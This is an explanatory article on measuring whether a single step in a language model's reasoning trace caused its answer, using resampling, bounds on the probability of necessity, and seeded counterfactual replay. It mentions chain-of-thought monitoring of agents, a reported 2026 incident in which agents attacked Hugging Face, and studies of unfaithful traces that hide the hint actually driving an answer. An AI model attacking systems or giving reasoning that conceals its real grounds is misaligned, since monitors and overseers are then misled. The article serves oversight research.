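# Estimating whether a single reasoning step caused a language model's answer, from sampled outputs

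## What does it mean to ask whether one reasoning step mattered?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text before it gives an answer or takes an action. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to hundreds of sentences. Some sentences, such as a change of plan or a convenient assumption, seem to have decided the answer. Whether a given sentence really contributed to the answer is a causal question, and reading the trace is a poor way to answer it. Researchers instead have the model write the rest of the trace again many times from a chosen point, and compare how often it gives the same answer with and without the sentence.

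The question matters in practice because people now oversee AI agents partly through their reasoning traces. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says it is common to have a language model monitor an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. A monitor can block an action before it does harm, and it helps to know whether the sentence it flagged affects what the agent does next.

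Reviewers face the same problem after an incident. In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, drew on about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, partly to explain why agents joined in. Transcripts show what an agent wrote before it acted, but investigators have to run the model again to find out what that writing contributed to the action. METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, according to the news site The Decoder.

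### How a trace comes about

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the network takes in everything written so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts over. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the high scores. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

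P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature (T) of 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 94% and 6%, and at T = 2 they become 67% and 33%. As T approaches zero, the top token wins almost every draw. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a temperature of 0.7 in *Thought Branches*, their study of resampling in reasoning models. At that temperature, the same two tokens would have probabilities of 88% and 12%. They also set a "top-p" of 0.95, which means that the software draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.

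Every token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so a small early difference can greatly change the text that follows. Bogdan and Macar explain in a plain-language account of their work that neural networks are deterministic but reasoning models are not, because they use sampling. In their example, a model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four bits, which gives 20 but overlooks a leading zero. At the thirteenth sentence, it switched to converting the number to decimal first and reached the correct answer, 19. When the researchers kept the prompt and the first twelve sentences fixed and resampled from that point, other thirteenth sentences mostly led to wrong answers.

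A step is one unit of a trace, usually a sentence or a paragraph. Bogdan and Macar chose sentences because a trace has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens and because a sentence often makes a single point. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut their traces at blank lines. The prefix is the prompt plus all the steps up to a chosen point. A rollout is a new continuation that the model samples from a prefix, through to the final answer. The original trace was sampled the same way. Each possible answer has some probability given the prefix, but calculating it exactly would mean adding up every continuation the model could write, so researchers estimate it by counting answers among rollouts.

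### An agent approves a payment

The rest of the discussion uses an invented case in which an agent handles payment requests. In the trace for one request, the agent writes "the manager has probably already signed off" and then approves the payment. A reviewer samples 100 rollouts from the prefix that ends with this sentence. The reviewer then replaces the sentence with a different one that the model sampled at the same point, and runs another 100.

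| Sentence at the chosen point | Rollouts that approve | Rollouts that do not |
|---|---|---|
| "the manager has probably already signed off" | 90 | 10 |
| a different sampled sentence | 30 | 70 |

If we ignore sampling error, the rate is p = 0.9 with the step and q = 0.3 without it. The difference, p − q = 0.6, is the step's average effect.

### Three questions about a step

Someone who asks whether the sentence about the manager "mattered" may want to know how much it changes the probability of approval, or how often sentences with that much effect occur across many traces. Or they may want to know whether, in this one trace, the agent approved the payment because of the sentence.

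Resampling is well suited to measuring how much a step changes the probability of an answer. Du and colleagues did this for mathematics problems by sampling 50 rollouts at every step and recording how many reached the same final answer as the original trace. In one geometry problem, the model checked its work twice. The first check, for an error in the problem setup, left the probability of the final answer unchanged. The second, for an error in the coordinates of point A, found a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%. The two checks are hard to tell apart by reading them, and language models also did badly when Du and colleagues asked them to pick out the influential steps from the text alone.

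An estimate of a step's effect always depends on what the step is compared with. The reviewer of the payment compares the sentence about the manager with a different sentence. Du and colleagues compare a step with whatever the model would write if it continued freely from the prefix, which may well be the same thought in other words. They point out that a strong model working out a logical expression may reach the right result from any point in its trace, so a step that computes a necessary part of the expression has no effect by their measure, even though a substantively different step in its place might have led to a wrong answer.

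The frequency of influential steps describes a whole collection of traces. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they could be at least 95% confident that it shifted the probability of the answer by more than ten percentage points. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with its extended "thinking" mode switched off, only 1.8% of steps in one set of mathematics problems met that standard. Yet on the hardest problems, from the American AIME competition, nearly every response contained at least one such step. These findings give a reviewer useful background, since they suggest that a sentence picked at random from a trace probably did very little, but they don't show whether the particular sentence a monitor has flagged mattered.

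Macar and colleagues relied more heavily on collections of sentences in their study of how a model screens résumés. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and then pooled sentences with similar content. One rollout provides almost no information about a single sentence's effect, but the pooled rollouts gave a reliable estimate for a type of sentence. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified pushed strongly towards rejection, though the pooled estimate doesn't show whether such a remark caused the rejection of a particular application.

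The remaining claim is that, in this single trace, the agent would have held the payment back if it had not written that the manager had probably signed off. The 60-point rise in approvals describes the model at that prefix and would be the same if the recorded run had happened to end in a refusal, so it does not establish this claim. The 30 of 100 rollouts that approve without the sentence do not show that the agent would have approved anyway, because this run may or may not have been like those 30. The counts narrow the range of possible values for the probability that the sentence was necessary, but they do not determine a single value without further assumptions.

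### Only one of the two runs happened

The effect of a treatment t on a unit u, relative to a control c, is the difference Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u), where Yₜ(u) is the outcome if the unit receives t and Y꜀(u) is the outcome if it receives c instead. A unit may be a person, a plot of land or, here, one run of an agent. Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, so the effect can't be observed. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

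In the payment example, the outcome is 1 if the run ends in approval and 0 otherwise, and the treatment is the sentence about the manager. The recorded run contains the sentence and ends in approval, so Yₜ(u) = 1. If the run would not have ended in approval without the sentence, Y꜀(u) = 0 and the effect is 1. If it would still have ended in approval, Y꜀(u) = 1 and the effect is 0. Y꜀(u) is not in the log because the run without the sentence never took place.

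Holland's own examples were a schoolchild and a light switch. A fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the standard one, so no later test can reveal what the other score would have been. A light switch can be flicked up and down to compare the results, but Holland observed that this works only because people assume the room behaves the same way from one moment to the next. If the light had already been going on and off for no apparent reason, a couple of flicks would be weak evidence that the switch controlled it.

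Like the switch, a language model can be tested repeatedly from the same starting state. A reviewer can restore the prefix exactly, whereas no one can return a fourth grader to an earlier state, and an earlier rollout does not affect a later one as long as the model and its surroundings are reset. But two rollouts from an identical prefix can end differently because the random draws differ, so a second run without the sentence does not reveal what the first would have done without it. The probability of approval stays constant across rollouts from the same prefix.

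Holland described two ways around the problem. His scientific solution is to assume that the unit would respond now as it did before, or as a similar unit does. Careful work can make this assumption believable, but no data can fully test it. His statistical solution is to estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on an individual unit, using some units for the treatment and others for the control. Resampling takes the statistical approach, with rollouts as the population. The reviewer has more control than most experimenters, because they can choose exactly which sentence goes into the prefix and draw as many rollouts as the budget allows.

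The average effect need not describe any individual run. No single run has an effect of 0.6, because in each one the sentence either changed the decision or didn't. This assumes there is a definite fact about how that run would otherwise have gone, which is disputed for a process that draws at random. Holland also thought that statistics should concentrate on measuring the effects of causes rather than deducing the causes of a given effect. An incident reviewer has to deduce causes, because the approval has already happened and needs to be explained.

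### Influence is not faithfulness

Researchers call a trace faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the answer, and they have found many unfaithful traces. A sentence in an unfaithful trace can still influence the answer. Suppose the agent tends to approve requests from a familiar supplier but never mentions the supplier in its trace. Its remark about the manager is then at best part of the explanation, but the remark can raise approvals from 30 to 90 in 100 because every later token depends on the text before it.

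Macar and colleagues produced traces of this kind on purpose. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer, and kept 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose a trace that ended in the hinted answer and did not mention the hint. They then pasted the opening sentences of these traces after the same questions with the hint removed. The model still gave the hinted answer more often than it otherwise would, so the sentences carried the hint's influence without mentioning it.

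A model may openly say that it is following a cue without that statement affecting its answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, in its thinking mode, 100 everyday moral disputes, with and without a cue in the prompt suggesting which side to take. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it, and the model sided with the cue 95% of the time. In one of their examples, the probability of the final answer stayed close to 100% throughout, so no step could have raised it much. A common test of faithfulness would pass a response that follows the cue and says so, even though the sentence mentioning the cue may have had no effect because the prompt had already settled the answer.

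## What do outcome rates say about necessity and sufficiency in a single trace?

In the payment example, the approval rate is 0.9 with the sentence about the manager and 0.3 with a different sentence. These rates limit the probability that the recorded approval depended on the sentence to between 67% and 78%, but they don't establish whether it did. The reasoning behind such limits comes mostly from epidemiology and law, where courts have to decide whether exposure to a hazard caused someone's illness.

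### Three probabilities of causation

Judea Pearl defined three probabilities of causation in 1999. In *Probabilities of causation*, Tian and Pearl (2000) showed how tightly data can bound them. As before, Yₜ and Y꜀ are a run's outcomes with the step and with the stated alternative, and 1 means the answer occurs.

- The probability of necessity (PN) concerns a run in which the step and the answer both occurred. It is the probability that the answer would not have occurred without the step: PN = P(Y꜀ = 0 | step present, answer present).
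- The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns a run in which both were absent. It is the probability that adding the step would have produced the answer: PS = P(Yₜ = 1 | step absent, answer absent).
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) concerns any run from the prefix. It is the probability that the answer would occur with the step and would not occur without it: PNS = P(Yₜ = 1 and Y꜀ = 0).

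Someone reviewing the recorded approval needs to know PN, because the sentence and the approval both happened. PS is relevant to someone looking at a payment that the agent held back, who wants to know whether the sentence about the manager would have led the agent to approve it. Tian and Pearl explain that PS assesses whether the cause can produce the effect, while PN depends on the absence of other processes that could explain the effect. Courts mostly care about PN, since a plaintiff must prove that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's action.

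### Four kinds of run

If each run has a definite outcome with the sentence and a definite outcome with the alternative, there are only four kinds of run. The last two columns of the table show two ways to divide 100 runs among these kinds, and both fit the observed rates.

| Kind of run | Approves with the sentence | Approves with the alternative | Fewest that depend on the sentence | Most that depend on the sentence |
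|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only with | yes | no | 60 | 70 |
| Only without | no | yes | 0 | 10 |
| Always | yes | yes | 30 | 20 |
| Never | no | no | 10 | 0 |

In both columns, 90 runs end in approval with the sentence ("only with" plus "always") and 30 end in approval with the alternative ("only without" plus "always"). We can learn those two totals from rollouts, but not how the runs divide among the four kinds.

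The limits follow from a little algebra. Let a, b, c and d be the shares of the four kinds, in the order of the table. Then

a + c = p, b + c = q, and a + b + c + d = 1.

PNS is a, the share of runs that approve only with the sentence. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a = p − q + b, and since b can't be negative, a is at least p − q. It is also at most p, because a + c = p. And it is at most 1 − q, because the runs that fail to approve with the alternative are the "only with" and "never" runs, so a + d = 1 − q. Together,

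max(0, p − q) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p, 1 − q).

The recorded run contains the sentence and ends in approval, so it must be an "only with" run or an "always" run. PN is the share of "only with" runs among these two types, a / (a + c), which equals PNS divided by p. Similarly, a run with neither the sentence nor the approval must be "only with" or "never", so PS is PNS divided by 1 − q. In the example, between 60 and 70 of the 90 approvals depend on the sentence, so PN is between 0.67 and 0.78. PS is between 0.86 (60/70) and 1 (70/70).

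Tian and Pearl derived their bounds with a computer program that finds the highest and lowest values possible across every division of cases consistent with the data. The bounds are therefore sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further assumptions. More rollouts would improve the estimates of p and q, but the gap between 0.67 and 0.78 would remain even if the reviewer knew both rates exactly.

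*WorldKernel* (2026) shows that outcome rates do not determine the probability of necessity (PN). It describes two causal models with the same outcome rates, 0.7 with a treatment and 0.5 without it. In one, the treatment never prevents the outcome, and PN is 0.286. In the other, the outcomes with and without the treatment are statistically independent, and PN is 0.5. Given the full tables of rates, the language model Claude gave a PN of 0.40 all five times, which is wrong for both causal models.

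The bounds hold even without the disputed assumption that a run has a definite outcome under the path it did not take. Watson and Beckers (2026) prove in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* that processes with irreducible randomness can produce the same combinations of actual and counterfactual outcomes as deterministic ones. A reviewer who thinks the run that did not happen has only a probability of approval can therefore use the same bounds.

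The calculation also assumes that the outcome is yes or no. If an agent could approve the payment, refuse it or ask the manager, the simplest solution is to count everything except approval as one outcome. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (Shu, Wang and Li, 2025) derives bounds for several alternatives and several outcomes at once. A reviewer could use its formulas to bound the probability that the agent would approve given one sentence, refuse given another and ask the manager given a third.

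### Why the prefix has to stay fixed

Two rates are enough only if there is no confounding, meaning that nothing influences both whether the step appears and how the run ends. Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how badly confounding can mislead. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients assigned to the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 assigned no drug. On those figures, only an eighth of the deaths among people who took the drug are in excess of the number expected without it. But among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users.

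Together, the two sets of figures imply that every user who died would have survived without the drug. Half of the self-selecting patients were non-users, so their deaths amount to 14 per 1,000 of the whole group. The experiment found that 14 per 1,000 would die if nobody took the drug. The non-users account for all of those deaths, so none of the users would have died without it. PN is therefore 1, although the experiment alone suggested one in eight. Terminally ill patients had avoided the drug, which the experiment could not show.

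Comparing traces from many payment requests, with and without the sentence about the manager, has a similar problem. The agent might write the sentence mainly when handling routine invoices, which it would approve anyway. Traces with the sentence would then have a high approval rate even if the sentence had no effect.

Resampling from a fixed prefix removes this problem. The invoice, the instructions and all the earlier reasoning are the same in every rollout, and the probabilities for the next token depend only on the text so far, provided that the model, the sampling settings and any tools the agent uses stay the same. So p, the rate the reviewer measures by inserting the sentence, is also the rate for runs in which the model writes that sentence itself. The same is true of q and the alternative sentence.

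Keeping prefixes separate also preserves information. Suppose the agent handles equal numbers of domestic and foreign invoices, and the sentence raises the approval rate from 10% to 90% for domestic invoices but lowers it from 90% to 10% for foreign ones. The pooled approval rate is 50% with or without the sentence, so from the pooled rates alone, PN could be anything from 0 to 1. But in 100 domestic runs with the sentence, 90 approve, and at least 80 of those approvals depend on it. In 100 foreign runs with the sentence, 10 approve. At least 80 of the 100 total approvals therefore depend on the sentence, even though its average effect is zero.

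Kuroki and Cai (2006), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, show in general that computing the bounds within subgroups and then combining them can narrow the range. In an example from *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025), an exposure lowers the overall rate of the outcome by 20 percentage points, yet PN is at least 0.6. If a reviewer samples from a single prefix, subgroups based on anything before the step cannot narrow the bounds further, because everything before the step is the same in every sample. Data on what happens after the step may still help. Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, tighten the bounds with data on mediators, which are events through which a cause acts. In a trace, the mediators would be later steps, but the method needs further assumptions about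 how the original step acts through them.

### Showing necessity and ruling it out

The width of the range depends on where the two rates lie as well as on the difference between them.

| p | q | Average effect | PNS | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.67 to 0.78 | 0.86 to 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.11 | 0.50 to 1 |
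| 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 to 0.60 | 0.98 to 1 | 0.60 to 0.61 |

If the agent approves the payment at a rate of 0.60 with the sentence and 0.01 without it, an approval that follows the sentence almost certainly depended on it. The average effect is practically the same as in the original example, but we can draw a much firmer conclusion about the recorded run. The sentence is still far from sufficient, since the agent withholds the payment in 40% of the runs that contain it.

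When the approval rate is 0.95 with the sentence and 0.90 without it, the agent approves nearly everything either way, so the chance that a particular approval needed the sentence is at most 11%. PS is still at least 0.5, because at least half of the few runs that end without approval when the sentence is missing would have ended in approval with it.

Equal approval rates are the easiest to misread. If the rate is 50% with or without the sentence, the sentence may have changed nothing, because half the runs would approve either way and half would never approve. Or it may have changed every decision, causing approval in half the runs and preventing it in the other half. Sampling more rollouts would not show which description is closer to the truth. A reviewer could therefore conclude that the sentence has no effect on the approval rate, but not that it made no difference to this approval.

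A step was probably necessary if the answer is much more common after it than after its alternative. When the answer's rate after the step (p) exceeds its rate after the alternative (q), the probability of necessity (PN) is at least 1 − q/p. This lower limit depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so it can be high even when the answer is rare. It is at least 95% when q is no more than a twentieth of p. If the answer appears in 2% of rollouts after the step and 0.05% after the alternative, at least 97.5% of the answers that follow the step depended on it.

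The upper limit of PN is (1 − q)/p, or 1 if that is smaller. Showing that PN is at most 5% requires a q of at least 95%, so the answer must be nearly certain without the step. When p and q add up to 1 or less, the upper limit is 1, and the rates cannot rule out that the step was necessary. This is the case for rare actions, although resampling can sometimes show that a step was necessary for one. Suppose an agent deletes a log file in 3% of rollouts, with or without a suspicious sentence in its trace. The sentence has no average effect, but it could still have been necessary in the run where the agent deleted the file.

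Courts have long used a rough version of the lower limit. According to Tian and Pearl, they often hold a defendant responsible if the exposure more than doubles the risk. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) also shows that a ratio above 2 guarantees a PN above 50%, which meets the standard of "more probable than not". PN can still exceed 50% when the ratio is below 2. For example, at rates of 0.7 and 0.5 the ratio is 1.4, but PN could be as high as 0.71.

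### If the step never prevents the answer

The uncertainty about PN comes entirely from the "only without" runs, in which the step prevents an answer that would otherwise occur. Monotonicity is the assumption that there are no such runs. Epidemiologists call this assumption "no prevention", meaning exposure to the hazard never protects anyone.

If b = 0, the equations have a single solution. The "always" runs make up a share q, the "only with" runs a share p − q, and

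PN = (p − q)/p = 1 − q/p.

Under monotonicity, PN equals the excess fraction, (p − q)/p. In the payment example, the agent approves 90 of 100 requests with the sentence and would have approved 30 without it, so 60 of the 90 approvals are excess and PN is 0.67. PS is (p − q)/(1 − q), or 0.86, and PNS is the average effect, 0.6. Without monotonicity, the excess fraction is only the lower bound on PN, provided p is at least q.

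Epidemiologists used the ratio long before they agreed on what it measured. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, found that textbooks confused at least three different concepts. In their main example, a group of former soldiers was exposed to radiation from a nuclear test, and 24 of them develop leukaemia within 20 years. Without the radiation there would have been 18 cases, so the excess fraction is 6/24, or 25%. The radiation might have caused six cases and not affected the other 18. Or it might have contributed to all 24 by making each appear five years early, which would also produce six extra cases by the end of the period.

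An etiologic case is one to which the exposure contributed. According to the paper, "All excess cases are etiologic cases, but not vice versa". Similarly, in a trace, the sentence about the manager might lead the agent to approve a request that it would otherwise have approved several steps later for a different reason. PN excludes that approval because it would have happened anyway, even though the sentence contributed to it.

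Robins and Greenland followed this in 1989 with an analysis of individual risk as a random process, and Watson and Beckers credit them with the bound on PN. Pearl added the bounds on PS and PNS ten years later. Tian and Pearl then showed that the bounds are sharp and hold under a weaker assumption about confounding. They also objected to calling the excess fraction an "attributable fraction", arguing that it is a ratio of frequencies and measures attribution only if someone can defend the causal assumptions behind it.

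### Does text satisfy monotonicity?

Rollouts can refute monotonicity but can't confirm it. If the answer is less common with the step than without it, the step must sometimes prevent the answer. If the answer is more common with the step, the step may still prevent it in some runs, as many as 10 in 100 in the payment example.

The content of a trace often gives reasons to expect runs in which a step prevents the outcome it usually promotes. After writing that the manager has "probably" signed off, an agent might notice that it is guessing and decide to check, in a run where a blander sentence would have led straight to approval. Checking earlier work usually helps, as in the geometry problem where it uncovered a wrong sign, but a model can also "correct" something that was right. A researcher studying a toxin may know enough biology to argue that it never protects anyone. It is hard to imagine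 a comparable argument about a sentence, because a sentence alters the probabilities of every token that follows it.

Random sampling creates a second difficulty. Watson and Beckers show that if outcomes are genuinely random even after every cause has been accounted for, monotonicity requires extreme probabilities. In each possible state of the background causes, the answer must be either certain with the step or impossible without it. Rates of 0.9 and 0.3 from one fixed prefix don't meet that condition. In their framework, if there are no hidden causes, the outcomes with and without the step are independent, and the probabilities take definite values:

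PN = 1 − q, PS = p, and PNS = p(1 − q).

For the payment, these values are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.63. The sentence would prevent an approval in 3 of 100 runs. All three values lie within the general bounds, and PN is slightly above the excess fraction of 0.67. Whether a language model's runs should be treated as independent in this way depends on which random draws the actual and counterfactual runs share, and the outcome rates don't show which draws those are.

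Watson and Beckers also propose a milder assumption, stochastic monotonicity. Under this assumption, the step does not lower the probability of the answer in any background state, but it may still prevent the answer in an individual run. Their formula then gives a PN between 0.67 and 0.75 for the payment, a range only a little narrower than the one without any assumption.

How much a mistaken assumption of monotonicity matters depends on the rates. When p is at least q, the share of runs in which the step prevents the answer is at most the smaller of q and 1 − p. Monotonicity therefore adds little if the answer almost never occurs without the step or almost always occurs with it. When p is 0.6 and q is 0.01, assuming it changes PN by less than two percentage points. When both are 0.5, the rates alone allow any PN from 0 to 1, and monotonicity sets it to exactly 0. For text, it is safer to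 report the excess fraction as a minimum for PN.

### Scoring steps by necessity and sufficiency

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies these probabilities to reasoning traces to remove steps that a model does not need. The outcome is a correct answer. The method first checks whether a trace leads to the correct answer and, if it does, sets the trace's sufficiency to 1. Then, for each step in turn, it substitutes an alternative, has a model write several continuations that avoid the original idea, and has a second model score them. The step's PNS is 1 minus the average score, and the method deletes the step if its PNS is below a threshold.

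The method relies on the lemma that PNS equals 1 − q when p is 1. This follows from the bounds, since max(0, 1 − q) and min(1, 1 − q) both equal 1 − q. If every run with the step gives the answer, there are no "only without" or "never" runs, so a share q of the runs are "always" and the remaining 1 − q are "only with". The lemma therefore holds without a separate assumption of monotonicity.

But one success does not show that p is 1, because a trace that leads to the correct answer half the time will pass the check half the time. If p is really 0.5 and q is 0.2, the formula returns a PNS of 0.8, although PNS cannot exceed 0.5.

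A possible defence is that Yu and colleagues define p for the whole trace, including the steps after the one under examination. A finished trace often settles the answer, so its p may well be close to 1. But this compares a complete trace that is already known to succeed with continuations that the model has to write from scratch. If a filler sentence makes no difference and comes at a point where half of all continuations succeed, it still receives a score of 0.5, because the outcome was uncertain at that point.

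Another problem is that the scoring model rates each alternative trace for "coherence and logical integrity", as well as whether its final answer is correct. Suppose nine of ten alternatives reach the correct answer, but their reasoning is clumsy and the average rating is 0.5. The step's score is then 0.5, whereas 1 − q is 0.1. In some experiments, one model wrote the original trace and a different one wrote the alternatives, so the score partly reflects how the two models differ. The score may be a useful measure of how well a model can reason without the step, but it isn't the probability that the answer depended on that step.

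The method worked well for shortening traces. The table gives some results for grade-school problems (GSM-8k), harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and the AIME competition. "Direct" means the same model wrote the alternatives, and "external" means a different model did.

| Problems and models | Steps per trace | Tokens per trace | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-8k, Qwen, direct | 8.1 → 2.0 | 114 → 27 | 90.0% → 97.0% |
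| MATH-500, Qwen, external | 50.3 → 11.0 | 743 → 201 | 87.6% → 94.3% |
| AIME, DeepSeek, direct | 120.3 → 96.9 | 2,439 → 2,083 | 25.0% → 25.0% |
| AIME, DeepSeek, external | 157.8 → 68.3 | 3,053 → 1,639 | 79.2% → 92.6% |

These accuracy figures are outcome rates, which can limit how often the deleted steps were necessary, even without the scores. On GSM-8k, 3% of answers were wrong after pruning, so the deleted steps can have been necessary for a correct answer on at most 3% of all questions, or about 3% of those the model originally got right. In the direct test on AIME, accuracy did not change either way, but 75% of answers were wrong after pruning. From these totals alone, the deleted steps could have been necessary for all of the original correct answers or for none of them.

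The improvements in accuracy also count against monotonicity, the assumption that replacing a step with an incorrect one never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Yu and colleagues use this assumption in an appendix to prove a second version of their result. On GSM-8k, at least 7 in 100 questions went from wrong to right when steps were deleted. This suggests that some steps were hindering the model, but it doesn't strictly refute monotonicity, because deleting a step is different from corrupting it and a second attempt may succeed by luck.

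The researchers then trained three small models on 1,229 pruned traces. All three wrote shorter traces afterwards, but the effect on accuracy was mixed. On MATH-500, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview improved from 84.6% to 91.7%, while training on the unpruned traces instead lowered its score to 82.8%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B improved from 76.4% to 78.2% with the pruned traces and to 81.6% with the unpruned ones. Pruned traces can evidently be good training material, whether or not the scores used to select them accurately estimate PNS.

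A later study, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), avoids the problem with the scoring model by counting how many new continuations reach the correct answer. It corrupts a step, lets the model continue from there, and treats the step as important if runs that had succeeded now fail. On ten questions, pruning raised the average PNS of the remaining steps from 0.41 to 0.88. Some of that rise occurs because removing the lowest-scoring steps increases the average of the rest. The method also still assumes that the original trace succeeds. Bounding PN for a particular step would also require resampling from the prefix that includes the original step, to measure p in the same way as q.

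## Can replaying the same random seed show what would have happened?

Outcome rates confine the probability of necessity (PN) to a range because they don't show how the recorded run's own random draws would have turned out with a different step. One proposal is to keep those draws, change the step and let the model continue. The sentence about the manager counts as necessary for the approval if the agent now holds the payment back instead of approving it. Researchers can run this replay, and it has some good uses. But its result for a single trace depends on how the software converts random numbers into words, and many ways of doing that produce exactly the same outcome rates.

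### Same draws, different word

A computer usually gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) note that reusing the seed is not enough, because the rerun starts partway through the response and a generator restarted from the seed would supply its numbers at the wrong positions. They instead save the generator's state at every token.

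The replay also needs a fixed rule for turning random numbers into a token. Chatzi and colleagues use the Gumbel-max trick:

1. The network gives every token t in the vocabulary a probability P(t).
2. For every token, the software draws a random number G(t) from the Gumbel distribution. It can do this by drawing a number V evenly between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(−ln V).
3. The software writes the token with the highest total, ln P(t) + G(t). Over many draws, each token wins with exactly the probability P(t).
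4. Someone then changes a word in the finished text. The network computes new probabilities for the next position, the software regenerates the same G(t) for that position, and the token with the highest total wins again.
5. The new token joins the text, and the replay continues in the same way to the end.

Suppose the payment decision depends on one token, "approve" or "hold", and the random numbers in the recorded run are 0.2 for "approve" and 1.0 for "hold". With the sentence about the manager, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Adding each random number to the natural log of its token's probability gives totals of 0.09 and −1.30, so the agent approves the payment. With the alternative sentence, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, the totals are −1.00 and 0.64, and the agent holds the payment. If the random numbers had been 1.5 and 0.1, the agent would have approved the payment with either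 sentence.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar method for text whose random numbers were not saved. Those numbers can be partly inferred from the text, because each token that appears must have had the highest total at its position. The algorithm draws a plausible winning total, draws a lower total for every other token, and subtracts the network's scores to get random numbers that could have produced the text. If the replay runs past the end of the original text, the algorithm draws new random numbers.

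Many sets of random numbers could have produced the same text, so the algorithm can only sample from them. For the one-token payment decision, the payment would be held in two-thirds of replays with inferred numbers and approved in one-third. If the original numbers had been saved, replaying them would give a single definite decision.

### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag (2019) introduced the Gumbel-max trick to this field in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. They wanted to find episodes in which a different treatment policy would probably have changed a patient's outcome, so that doctors could review them. They demonstrated the method on a simulation of sepsis care.

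They first showed how a simpler sampler can go wrong. It places the outcomes side by side on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a segment as long as its probability, and picks the outcome whose segment contains a random number. In their example, four outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and a different action changes these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. Outcome 2 occurred under the original action. If the segments are in numerical order, replaying the same random number under the other action gives outcome 3. If outcomes 3 and 4 trade places on the line, the replay gives outcome 4. The order of the segments doesn't affect the probabilities, so no data could show which order is right. The switch to outcome 3 is also odd because the other action made outcome 3 less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before.

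Oberst and Sontag ruled out such switches with a condition called counterfactual stability. If token t occurred, another token s may replace it in the counterfactual only if the change raised the probability of s by a larger factor. If P is the original probability and P′ the new one, the condition is

P′(s) / P(s) > P′(t) / P(t).

Gumbel-max sampling satisfies this condition. Chatzi and colleagues illustrate it with a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, whose probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The software samples A. A change to the text then raises the probability of A to 0.7 and lowers that of B to 0.3. Since A has become more likely and B less likely, the replay must give A again, whereas a new draw would give B 30% of the time. If the software had originally sampled B, the replay would switch to A in a quarter of cases.

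When there are only two possible results, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity. Assuming counterfactual stability for the payment therefore means assuming that the sentence never prevents an approval.

### What the replays showed

Chatzi and colleagues tested their method on two small open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. In one test, Llama wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a treasure island and loses everyone she loves. They renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and replayed the rest with the same random draws. The next two sentences stayed almost the same, but the captain then wished for her lost love to return, and the story ended happily. When they deleted the word "trusty" from a description of her ship, only the last few words changed.

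They also ran a larger test with 2,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They replaced one randomly chosen token in the first half of each response and, separately, one in the second half. After each replacement, they regenerated the rest of the response once with the saved draws and once with new ones. The replayed text was closer to the original than the text from new draws for both models and at every setting they tried, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. Replaying the draws also helped with the sampler that places tokens along a line, although less than with Gumbel-max.

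In a third test, the models invented census records, and the researchers changed each person's sex and replayed the later entries. With Llama, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when the record described them as women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when it described them as men. This pattern was not visible in the original records, where men and women had identical median incomes. Sampling new entries from the edited records could also have revealed the average shift. Replaying them adds a claim about each individual record, and that claim depends on the sampler.

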